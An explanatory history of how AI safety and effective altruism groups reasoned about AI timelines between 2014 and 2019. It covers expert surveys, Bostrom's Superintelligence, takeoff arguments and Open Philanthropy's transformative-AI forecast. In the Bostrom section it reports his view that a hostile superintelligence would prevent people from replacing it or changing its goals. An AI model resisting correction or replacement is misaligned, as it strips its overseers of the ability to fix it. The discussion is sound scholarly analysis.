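# How the AI safety and effective altruism community reasoned about AI timelines, 2014 to 2019

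## The people, the question and the terms

An AI timeline is a person's or group's beliefs about when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing most human jobs as well as people do. Researchers have offered such guesses since AI research began in the 1950s. Between 2014 and 2019, the question became a practical one for a small community where the AI safety and effective altruism movements overlapped. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. Effective altruists use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Training safety researchers and developing their research both take years, so a donor who expected human-level AI in twenty years had reason to spend differently from one who expected it in two hundred.

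### The groups

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 so that philosophers, mathematicians, economists and computer scientists could work on large questions about the future of civilisation. It closed in April 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to speed up the creation of smarter-than-human AI. By 2003 Yudkowsky had come to see that matching such a system's goals to human values was a problem, now called alignment, and the institute shifted most of its research to it. The institute took its present name in 2013 and spent the next five years mainly on the mathematics underlying alignment.

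The large funder in this circle was Open Philanthropy. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). It has supported AI safety since 2015, according to its announcement that it was changing its name to Coefficient Giving (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

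Katja Grace and Paul Christiano noticed that little of what people knew about the arrival of advanced AI was written down, so they started AI Impacts in 2014 to collect and document it. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) started the same year. The EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* entry lists five founders, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the investor Jaan Tallinn. FLI gave grants and held meetings that brought AI researchers together with people from economics, law and ethics. Its *Our history* places these meetings in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. 80,000 Hours, which two Oxford students started in 2011, advises people on careers that do good and has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016.

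Much of the debate took place in public, on blogs and forums. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were among those who began writing on the group blog Overcoming Bias in 2006, and Yudkowsky moved to a new site, LessWrong, in 2009. Activity there fell steeply in 2015 and 2016, and the site relaunched in 2017 (*A Brief History of LessWrong*). The EA Forum opened in September 2014 with the stated aim of improving discussion and coordination among effective altruists (*Announcing The Effective Altruism Forum*). The AI Alignment Forum, for technical work, followed in October 2018 (EA Forum entry, *AI Alignment Forum*).

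These groups were not independent. AI Impacts had its office at MIRI and took money from FHI, FLI and Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, who wrote the two most useful reviews of timelines from the start of the period, was executive director of MIRI from 2011 to 2015, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. He wrote the second review for Open Philanthropy and acknowledged that it relied heavily on the work of AI Impacts. When two of these organisations gave similar dates, they may have been drawing on the same evidence and conversations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be.

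### How to read a timeline

A timeline given as a single year leaves out how sure the forecaster is. The usual practice is to ask for three years: those by which the forecaster gives a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the milestone has been reached. The 50% year is the median date. Here are two invented forecasters answering in 2014.

| | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance by 2034 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
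| Forecaster A | 2024 | 2050 | 2110 | about 25% |
| Forecaster B | 2040 | 2050 | 2070 | about 8% |

The last column comes from joining the stated points with straight lines, starting from zero in 2014. A goes from 10% to 50% over the 26 years after 2024, or about 1.5 percentage points a year, which gives roughly 25% in 2034. B reaches only 10% by 2040, which gives about 8% in 2034. Both would answer 2050 if asked for "the date", but A's probability for the next twenty years is about three times B's, and that is the number that matters to anyone deciding whether to fund safety research now. A also gives more weight to a very late date. Wide uncertainty stretches a distribution in both directions, which is why a person could say in these years that nobody knew when AI would come and also that it might come soon.

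Real surveys show the same pattern in a milder form. The table of polls in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a 2014 discussion post on Bostrom's book of that year, includes a poll at a 2011 conference with median answers of 2028, 2050 and 2150, and a poll of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence with 2020, 2050 and 2093. The medians for 50% are identical. By 2028, though, the conference figures give one chance in ten and the Greek figures, on the same straight-line reading, about one in five. (Each figure is the median of its own column, so no single respondent need have held all three.)

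The survey questions normally told respondents to assume that no catastrophe interrupts science, so their answers are earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. The medians can also leave out people who think the milestone may never come. Five of the 35 participants at the 2011 conference leaned that way, with varying confidence, and the published medians cover only the other 30.

### Four milestones

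A date also means little until the forecaster says what is to happen by then. Four terms recur in the writing of the period.

- *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do.
- *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is the milestone of the surveys. Vincent Müller and Bostrom, in the survey they ran in 2012 and 2013, defined it as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human; a survey of 2016 asked for more, namely every task done better and more cheaply than human workers do it.
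- *Transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy's term, is AI that brings a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution.
- *Superintelligence*, in Bostrom's sense, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

AGI was the most loosely used of the four terms. The Future of Life Institute wrote in a profile of Grace that many computer scientists expected AGI, but hardly any two agreed on when it would arrive.

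Forecasts of when HLMI will arrive depend on how it is defined. Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, suggested that an HLMI might be a machine that can match the median paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Someone worried about jobs might instead choose 70% of occupations, twelve months of training and the same cost as a human worker. Someone worried about losing control of AI might pick a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, and ask when a machine will equal the 90th-percentile worker in them at any price. A forecaster could give a different year for each definition without changing their view of how the technology will develop. Few published forecasts were nearly this precise, so Muehlhauser doubted that they could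 simply be pooled.

He also argued that, because machines improve unevenly across tasks, a system that reaches human level in the last occupation on such a list will probably already be far beyond human level in many of the others. AI may therefore pass "human level" without anyone noticing.

The same person will also hold different dates for different terms. The researchers in the Müller and Bostrom survey, taken together, gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of HLMI, and a 75% chance within thirty. Someone who shared that view and assumed that HLMI would arrive in 2050 would give superintelligence a 10% chance by 2052 and a 75% chance by 2080. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world, so it could come before or after HLMI. Narrower systems might remake the economy first, or firms and governments might be slow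 to use a machine that could already do most jobs.

Loose wording may have skewed a poll at AI@50, a 2006 conference. The question was when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Forty-one per cent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41% "never". Muehlhauser suspected that some respondents had taken "every aspect" to include consciousness, and that far fewer would have said "never" if the question had been about replacing people in almost all jobs. Another limitation is that many of the respondents were students.

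### What the community inherited

By 2014 there was a literature on AI timelines, but it gave little reason for confidence. In *How We're Predicting AI*, a 2012 paper from FHI and MIRI, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 dated predictions. They argued on theoretical grounds that such predictions were likely to be poor, and found that the experts in their collection contradicted each other. There were also about half a dozen earlier polls, most of them small and drawn from conference attendees who were there because the subject excited them.

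Muehlhauser pulled this material together in *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay that MIRI published in May 2013 and that the reading group for Bostrom's book used alongside the book. He began with a 2009 conversation in which Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a self-improving AI would arrive in the next 10 to 100 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson agreed that nothing in physics forbade it, but thought a few thousand years was a more reasonable estimate. Whether the work should start at once or could wait depended on which of them was right.

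Muehlhauser did not think experts could settle the question, because people become good at prediction when they get prompt feedback on their guesses, and nobody gets such feedback on predictions of when AI will first be created. He did give credit to the oldest survey, which Donald Michie published in 1973. Its most common answer for when computing would reach adult human level was "more than 50 years". That answer was on course to be correct, but it covers both Yudkowsky's later decades and Aaronson's millennia.

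Extrapolating trends looked more promising, but AI needs software as well as hardware. Computing power per dollar had grown steadily for decades, while progress in software came in fits and starts. Chess programs were the exception. By 1989 they had been improving at a regular rate for twenty years, and extrapolating that rate gave almost exactly the right date for a program to beat the human world champion. That year David Levy asked 43 participants at the computer chess championship when this would happen. One named the right year, 1997. Twenty-eight named later years, eleven of them 2010 or after, and one said never. Muehlhauser wanted a measure like chess strength for AI as a whole, one that rose predictably and whose upper end clearly meant human-level AI, but he knew of none.

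He then listed events that could speed progress up or slow it down, including an end to growth in computing power, a collapse of society, a discovery about how the brain works, reluctance to build machines more powerful than their makers, and a "Sputnik moment" that started a race between governments. Nobody could say which of these would happen, or in what order. He concluded that we should not be confident that AI would come within 30 years or that it would take more than 100, and that anyone confident of either "is pretending to know too much". By "confident" he meant 70% sure.

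The rule requires more than a 30% chance that AI comes after 2043, and more than a 30% chance that it comes by 2113. Muehlhauser thought that this constrained his own forecast "quite a lot", but a forecaster could satisfy both conditions with a median as early as 2030 or as late as 2150. The rule excludes near-certainty at either end, including a firm belief in Aaronson's thousands of years. Muehlhauser admitted that he had not explained in detail how his considerations led to those bounds. The essay is best read as an argument that the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims to know when AI will come, because experts are unreliable and there is no good trend to extend. Drawing on Philip Tetlock's forecasting research, Muehlhauser also urged people to state numerical probabilities, to name in advance the events that would show which way things were going, and to average many forecasts.

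Two years later his position had hardly changed. In the study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser gave his own 70% interval for HLMI as roughly 10 to 120 years, said even that was unstable, and wrote that people knew "very little" about timelines. By then he had noticed that when he occasionally changed someone's mind about part of the argument, such as what past failed predictions imply, their overall estimate rarely shifted. He thought people's estimates had perhaps never depended on the reasons they gave, and he allowed that this might be true of his own.

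### What AI could do in 2014 and in 2019

In 2014 neural networks could name the main object in a photograph with good accuracy, phones could transcribe clear speech, and a program from the London company DeepMind had learned to play several old Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. The best Go programs still lost to professionals, and no system could write a coherent page or keep up a conversation. In the 2016 version of his study, Muehlhauser wrote that a sceptic might still naturally think that the most general AI system could not beat the whole Atari library. Money was arriving quickly, however. He cited the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell's view that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the field began, and he wondered whether the tipping point in incentives that he had listed in 2013 was already under way then.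 By the end of 2019 DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the world's leading Go players, and other programs had defeated the world champions at the team game Dota 2 and reached the top league of StarCraft II. GPT-2, a language model from the company OpenAI, could continue almost any opening with several paragraphs of fluent prose, though it soon wandered off topic and made up facts. Each of the game-playing programs had needed enormous amounts of practice at its one game, and no system in 2014 or 2019 could have taken over an ordinary office job.

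## Bostrom's view: the date is unknown and may be late

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked what would happen once a superintelligence existed and how its makers could keep control of it. He called the second question the control problem. He treated timing as a side issue and discussed it in the first two chapters. In the preface, he wrote that a big breakthrough in AI seemed "somewhat likely" this century, that nobody knew for sure, and that his argument did not depend on one being near.

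### Why the first two chapters give no date

People have expected machines with human-level general intelligence since the first computers of the 1940s, when they often predicted that such machines were about twenty years away. Bostrom pointed out that the predicted date had since slipped by a year every year, so futurists in 2014 still often placed it a couple of decades away.

He called two decades a "sweet spot" for anyone predicting radical change. Twenty years is near enough to hold an audience's attention and far enough off to allow for breakthroughs nobody can yet describe. Shorter forecasts are easier to check, because a technology that will transform the world within ten years is usually in limited use already, and one that will do so within fifteen probably exists in a laboratory. A typical forecaster may also have about twenty years left to work, which limits how much a wrong prediction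 can damage their reputation.

Armstrong and Sotala found that people were especially willing to name a date about twenty years away, according to *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. The career explanation implies that older forecasters should name nearer dates, but in Katja Grace's edited version of the same collection, a predictor's age had almost no correlation with the number of years predicted (−0.017).

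The missed dates do not show that AI is impossible or will never come. Bostrom attributed them to technical problems that had turned out harder than the pioneers foresaw, which leaves open how hard the problems are and how much work remains. Forecasters had also overestimated some problems. In the late 1950s, several experts thought that a successful chess machine would have to capture the core of human thought, but a fairly simple special-purpose program proved to be enough. Bostrom himself extrapolated that Go programs might beat the world champion in about a decade, which was several years too slow. More often, though, AI researchers underestimated how hard it is to make a system work reliably in the real world.

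Bostrom considered two other ways of estimating when AI might come but did not rely on either. One was to extrapolate from economic history. Hanson had estimated that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years under industry. Another jump of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks, which is hard to imagine without machine minds.

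The other was evolution. Blind selection produced human intelligence, so engineers with enough computing power might repeat the process. Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of evolving nervous systems in a single year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer of 2013 performed about 3 × 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful roughly every 6.7 years, so another century at that rate would multiply computing power by about 10¹⁵, enough to reach only the bottom of the range. A programmer could avoid much of evolution's waste, but Bostrom could not tell whether that would reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

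The estimate is also uncertain because evolution may have needed luck to produce intelligence. Intelligent life might arise on only one in 10³⁰ of the planets where simple life begins. Intelligent beings would still find that it had arisen on their own planet, however rare that was, and engineers might need 10³⁰ simulations to repeat the result. The estimate therefore doesn't give a date for machine intelligence or a firm limit on how hard it is to build. The human brain is better evidence that machine intelligence is possible, because engineers could eventually copy its principles, but nobody can predict how fast brain science will uncover them.

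### The survey of 2012 and 2013

Bostrom also had the opinions of experts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported a questionnaire that they had sent to four groups between November 2012 and May 2013:

- PT-AI: participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. Most were theorists, and many distrusted large claims about progress.
- AGI: participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, held in Oxford in December 2012. Most did technical work and wanted the field to return to general AI as a goal.
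- EETN: members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers.
- TOP100: the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, who were older than the average academic and often American.

Müller and Bostrom coined the phrase "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid terms that people already associated with particular camps, though Bostrom changed "high-level" to "human-level" in the book. Respondents had to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". They gave the years by which they thought HLMI would exist with the usual probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. For each, they could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". They also answered a question about the step from HLMI to machines far beyond it.

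| Group | Replies | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Far beyond humans within 2 / 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 10% / 60% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 15% / 90% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 5% / 55% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 5% / 50% |
| Combined | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 10% / 75% |

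All the figures are medians. The combined 2040 could be misleading, because three of the four groups gave 2048 or 2050 for an even chance. It matches the median of the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 replies. A plain average of the four group medians would be 2047. About two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted.

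The medians also leave out everyone who ticked "never". Seven people did so for the 50% question and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% question. Counting those 28 as later than any stated year moves the 90% median to about the 60th percentile of the remaining answers, so 2075 is probably too early. The means (2036, 2081 and 2183) were much later than the medians because a few respondents named very distant years and nobody could name one before 2012.

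People who think HLMI is unlikely or a confused idea may not bother to answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused, and told Müller and Bostrom that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time. To test for this bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from the PT-AI and TOP100 groups and pressed them by email. Only three replied; the two from TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the one from PT-AI expected it later. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but three replies were too few to show such a pattern reliably.

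In answer to the last question, respondents on average gave a 31% chance that HLMI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity in the long run. The two conference groups put the chance of existential catastrophe at 18% and 24%, while EETN put it at 6% and TOP100 at 8%.

Two early summaries of the survey, AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* and the reading group's table, give the TOP100 group's years as 2022, 2040 and 2075, while the 2016 paperback of the book gives 2024, 2050 and 2070. Bostrom had not revised his figures, since the 2014 hardcover and the survey paper match the paperback. The years in the summaries are those of the combined row, so the most likely explanation is that someone copied the wrong line. This is an inference, as neither summary explains the difference. The summaries put the most-cited researchers' date for a 50% chance ten years too early. They are not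 independent, because Grace contributed to both. AI Impacts appears to have made a similar mistake in giving PT-AI's response rate as 43%, when 43 was the number of people who replied.

Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to gauge opinion, not to offer well-founded predictions. In the book, Bostrom drew what he called a weak conclusion from the survey, that HLMI had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by mid-century and a non-trivial chance of arriving considerably sooner or much later. He thought that was enough to make the topic worth a closer look. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, later responded to the survey with a poll of his own.

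### Later dates and a faster last step

Bostrom thought the respondents had put too little probability on late dates, and that a 10% chance of no HLMI by 2075, or even by 2100, was too low. A commenter on *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* asked whether Bostrom should trust his own opinion over the combined judgement of many experts. Bostrom's reason for doing so was that AI researchers had a poor record of predicting progress in their own field. The "never" answers, which the medians omit, also support putting more probability on late dates.

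Bostrom had once been more definite. In a 1998 paper, quoted in *Nick Bostrom* from Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of AI predictions, he outlined a case for superhuman AI within the first third of this century. He argued that hardware to match the brain would arrive between 2004 and 2024, and that scientists might understand the brain's basic principles well enough within about fifteen years. By 2014 he was no longer willing to derive a date from such arguments.

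On the step from human level to superintelligence Bostrom was bolder than his respondents, and thought it more likely than they did that the step would be short. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book, gives the formula behind this view:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Human developers supply the effort at first. Bostrom called the point at which the system becomes good enough at AI research to supply most of it the crossover. After that, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one, and growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises just as fast. Bostrom took faster takeoffs very seriously, but he did not rule out a slow one, in which AI rises gradually from human level to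 superintelligence.

Suppose that solving the control problem takes twenty years of research. If superintelligence comes thirty years after HLMI, researchers can start when HLMI arrives and finish with ten years to spare. If it comes one year after HLMI, researchers who waited will finish nineteen years late. So if the step from HLMI to superintelligence is short, the work has to begin before HLMI exists, whether HLMI arrives in 2030 or 2130. Bostrom also believed that people would get only one chance, because a hostile superintelligence would prevent them from replacing it or changing its goals. Knowing the date would still be useful, since someone who knew that HLMI was coming in 2130 could safely start in 2100, but nobody knew the date.

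Bostrom's argument does not need a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Quillette's *Superintelligence 10 Years On* (2024) begins its outline of the book's reasoning with four steps, none of which depends on a particular year: machines can out-think people, several paths lead to superintelligence, the intelligence explosion will be rapid, and the first superintelligence will gain a decisive advantage.

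The argument then depends heavily on the third step, where the experts gave Bostrom less support than they did on dates. Their combined median probability of a jump far beyond human ability within two years was 10%, and the TOP100 group's was 5%. Brundage collected other doubts. Hanson argued that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it and no single project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it progress faster, which weakens the link between effort and growth in Bostrom's formula. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio suggested that growing complexity might stall AI near human level. If any of them is right, people may have years to study human-level machines before anything stronger exists, and knowing the date of HLMI becomes much more useful.

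### Speed, order and deadlines

The later chapters mostly discuss what people should want to happen rather than what to expect. Bostrom's answer to whether superintelligence should come sooner or later depended on whose interests count. A "person-affecting" view, which considers only people alive now, favours speed because they will go on dying of age and disease while they wait. An impersonal view also counts everyone who might live in the future, which makes extinction so great a loss that even a long delay can be worthwhile if it reduces the risk.

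Bostrom also cared about the order in which technologies arrive. Brundage quotes his principle of differential technological development, under which society should slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up those that reduce it. The principle is hard to apply, for example to whole brain emulation, which means running a digital copy of a particular human brain. Bostrom wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (2014) that work towards emulation would probably lead to AI that borrows parts of the brain's design before anyone managed a good copy. He disliked that outcome because people could build such AI without understanding it. In the book he reached no strong conclusion about emulation research, and Brundage complained that he gave little guidance on which technologies to speed up or slow down.

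Bostrom clearly wanted people to use genetic engineering and other means to improve human intelligence and institutions before machine intelligence arrived, so that a more competent generation would oversee its arrival. Smarter people would also do computer science faster and so bring machine intelligence sooner, but he thought the benefits outweighed this on balance.

Bostrom opened his final chapter with a section called "Philosophy with a deadline", but the fable at the front of the book shows most clearly that the date of the deadline is unknown. A flock of sparrows decides to raise an owl as a helper. One of them asks whether they should first learn how to tame owls, but the others fly off to look for an egg. The two or three who stay behind start working on how to tame owls, without one to practise on. They don't know when the flock will return, and they constantly fear that it will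 be before they have finished.

### The misreading and the later statements

Some readers nevertheless took the book as a forecast that AI was close. In his article of September 2014, Bostrom objected that some unnamed reviewers seemed to think he had a strong opinion about timing, and said he had none. He complained that people wrote as if there were only two possible views of AI, that it would never live up to the hype or that it was just around the corner. He called leading researchers' estimate of a 50% chance of HLMI by 2050 not "entirely crazy", and added that it could come much sooner or very much later. In an interview published two days before the article, *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) answered "Nobody knows" when asked how long we had. He asked people to think of probability spread over a wide range of dates instead of a particular year.

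People continued to misread Bostrom after the correction. Brundage described numerous opinion pieces that tried to refute Bostrom's admirers, including Bill Gates and Elon Musk, by listing what AI could not yet do. Such limitations would be evidence against imminent superintelligence, but they have little bearing on the claim that safety research should start early because it may take decades.

Bostrom went on discussing superintelligence in public, including on a panel at the Asilomar conference of 2017, and in 2026 he returned to timing from a different side. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asked when people should launch a superintelligence if they could choose. His simplest model supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if a successful superintelligence brought everyone's death rate down to that of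 a healthy 20-year-old. If launching carries a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%. He then allowed for safety research that lowers the risk over time, so that waiting makes the launch safer while people go on dying of other causes. The best delay is short when safety improves very quickly, because little waiting is needed, and also when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. It is longest in between. For many settings he favoured moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

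These models treat the launch date as a choice, so they do not need a forecast of when the technology will be ready. They also use only the person-affecting view, which Bostrom had said in 2014 favours speed. In a note above the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warned that judging which timeline was best overall would mean considering other important factors. The paper is therefore weak evidence that he had changed his mind about caution, and even weaker evidence of when he expected AI to arrive.

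### Whether an unknown date can support urgency

In the preface Bostrom called superintelligence quite possibly the most important challenge humanity has ever faced, and near the end of the book he called meeting it "the essential task of our age". The argument for giving it that priority depends on a real chance that AI will arrive early, and not knowing the date isn't enough. If people knew nothing about when AI would come, it might be a thousand years away, and waiting for clearer signs might be sensible. Bostrom's numbers for the chance of early arrival came mainly from surveys and interviews whose answers he called inherently unreliable.

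However, it still holds if the survey's probabilities are heavily discounted. Halving every probability in the combined row leaves a 25% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 45% chance by 2075. For the chance of HLMI this century to be close to zero, the experts would have to be wrong by much more than this, and all in the same direction.

A better objection is that early work may be wasted. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most to HLMI, about a third of respondents ticked methods that were still completely unknown. Safety techniques devised in 2014 might not fit a machine built on such methods, and a mismatch becomes more likely the later the machine arrives. Bostrom thought late dates were more likely than the survey suggested, which favors waiting until the technology is clearer. But he also thought a short last step was more likely, so waiting too long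 would be risky.

Which of them should win depends on how much work is at stake. Brundage mentions that Musk had given $10 million for safety research, including $1.5 million for a centre that Bostrom would lead. Even a modest chance of HLMI by mid-century is enough to justify starting work on that scale. The claim that this is the essential task of the age needs far more support, because it ranks AI above every other problem, and that ranking depends on how much weight future generations deserve as well as on dates. Brundage, who admired the book, agreed that an intelligence explosion was worth serious research at once, but would not commit to the larger claim. Bostrom never said how small the chance of early arrival would have to be before the work could wait, so funders persuaded by the book still had to decide that themselves.

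## Open Philanthropy's view: a ten percent chance within twenty years is enough to act on

Open Philanthropy needed a view on AI timelines because it had to decide how to divide its money among many competing causes. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who led Open Philanthropy, claimed a "nontrivial likelihood" of transformative AI within the next 20 years. By this he meant "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness".

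An estimate is robust if further investigation would change it little. Karnofsky was fairly, but not highly, confident that the most thorough investigation possible would produce an estimate of at least 10%, and highly confident that it would produce one of at least 1%. Both figures are minimums, so his best guess can't be inferred from them. For example, he could have made both statements if he had expected a 75% chance that the investigation would produce an estimate of 20% and a 25% chance that it would produce one of 4%. His own estimate at the time should then have been the weighted average, 16%.

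Karnofsky was speaking for himself. In a companion post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he called his views fairly but not perfectly representative of those of the staff working on AI. In October 2024, Open Philanthropy included the May 2016 post in a list of its staff's main writings on AI, but added that it had no "institutional view" on the subject.

### What would count as transformative AI

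Karnofsky gave two definitions. The rough one asks for a transition at least on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The detailed one names three conditions, any of which is enough:

- AI systems could do everything that human scientists do, without human help, in developing a technology that people come to credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- AI systems could do, unaided and for about what it costs to employ people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
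- Surveillance, autonomous weapons or some other technology centred on AI becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of such a transition itself.

Neither definition strictly implies the other. Karnofsky thought that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one, and he used the detailed one for his forecast.

Karnofsky deliberately defined "transformative AI" broadly. A machine that could read the scientific literature, form hypotheses and design experiments might transform the world even if it could not do most other jobs. Nearly any system that qualified as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would also be transformative, unless it cost far more than human workers. A forecaster should therefore consider transformative AI by 2036 at least roughly as likely as HLMI by then. This made it easier for Karnofsky to reach 10%.

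Readers often took "transformative AI" to mean something smaller than Open Philanthropy intended. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, blamed this partly on talk of a "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means a much milder change. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than they did because of the Black Death or the two world wars. He added that AI need not have had its full effect by the forecast date. Much of the industrial revolution's eventual impact may have been unavoidable by 1810, before most of it had happened, and he thought developments in AI might similarly make later changes unavoidable decades before people felt them.

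### Surveys and hardware trends

Karnofsky began with expert surveys and trends in computing because he expected readers to want them first, but he gave them little weight. For both, he relied on Muehlhauser's study of timelines for Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser thought only one survey group, the TOP100 researchers, avoided the worst selection problems. The median and mean years by which that group expected a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence were both before 2036.

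Karnofsky mainly complained that the respondents had probably answered without much thought. Forecasters usually do better when they break a hard question into parts and investigate each, and he saw little sign that respondents had done so. He also listed errors that could push the answers in either direction. People who answer such surveys may be unusually enthusiastic about AI, which would make their dates too early. People who extrapolate from past progress may overlook how quickly the field was growing, which would make their dates too late. By 2016, for example, Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million and OpenAI's funders had committed $1 billion. Averaging many researchers' guesses would also give no extra weight to the few working on very general methods, even if one of those methods turned out to be enough.

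The computing trends came mostly from attempts to estimate when affordable computers would match the processing power of a human brain. Karnofsky read them as implying that this might already have happened or might well happen within 20 years. Muehlhauser placed very little weight on them because most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. He found it interesting that the extrapolations agreed with the surveys, but warned that the experts surveyed had probably heard of the best-known extrapolations, by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and might have borrowed their dates.

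Like Bostrom, he suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to pick a date a few decades away. He suggested repeating the TOP100 survey every three to five years and bringing together researchers with very different dates to exchange reasons and revise their estimates. He still thought the surveys gave some information, since experts could have agreed that HLMI was at least a century away but had not.

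### Talks with the technical advisers

Karnofsky put much more weight on long conversations with three machine learning researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They discussed whether AI would need a great many specialised insights or only a few general ones. People who expect many tend to think the brain uses a different procedure for each thing it does, so a machine scientist might need one method for reading papers and another for spotting which questions matter. People who expect a few tend to think the brain reuses a small set of procedures, with small changes, for tasks that only look different. Karnofsky thought neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view.

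Most past progress in AI had come from specialised methods, but Karnofsky believed that recent results gave some support to the general view. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had improved performance in several fields at once. In a yearly contest to label photographs, systems were scored on whether their five best guesses included the right label. The best system failed on 28.2% of photographs in 2010 and 3.6% in 2015, compared with 5.1% for a trained human. On a standard set of recorded telephone conversations, systems got about 24% of words wrong in 2011 and about 8% in 2015. DeepMind's Atari program did not need to be tuned for each game. Karnofsky's advisers had picked results that surprised AI researchers and left out some that mainly impressed the public, such as IBM's victory in the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

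On this basis, he called it a live possibility that further work on deep learning, with perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar generality, would produce systems that outperform people in enough fields to be transformative.

The advisers then tried to work out what was still missing. Over several months they drew up a list of "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do and that researchers had not managed to reproduce. Three other early-career researchers joined them after a meeting at Open Philanthropy's office. Karnofsky did not publish the list, but he reported four impressions from it:

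- The list was not clearly very long, though the group could easily have missed many problems.
- Some problems might share a solution, and more deep learning might solve many of them.
- None clearly required many major breakthroughs, decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain.
- Taken together, the group's own estimates gave at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

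He admitted that a single problem, such as learning from unlabelled data, could prove very hard and slow everything down, but he saw no reason to be confident that this would happen. He contrasted AI with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several difficult steps, some of which would clearly involve slow experiments and regulatory approval.

Muehlhauser had described a similar exercise, in which a forecaster lists what AI lacks and guesses the least time researchers would need to supply it. People mostly used it to argue that HLMI was not close, and it was partly why he confidently predicted that HLMI would not arrive within ten years. Karnofsky instead used his advisers' list to argue that early AI was not very unlikely. A list supports that conclusion only if it is nearly complete. Researchers often discover what is hard about a problem by working on it, so a short list could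 mean that little work was left or that nobody had yet looked closely enough.

### The record of false alarms

Early AI researchers had been badly wrong about dates, so some people told Karnofsky to heavily discount anything today's researchers said. Muehlhauser looked into this in a second report, *What should we learn from past AI forecasts?* (2016). He read or skimmed several histories of AI and tracked down many of the original predictions to read them in context.

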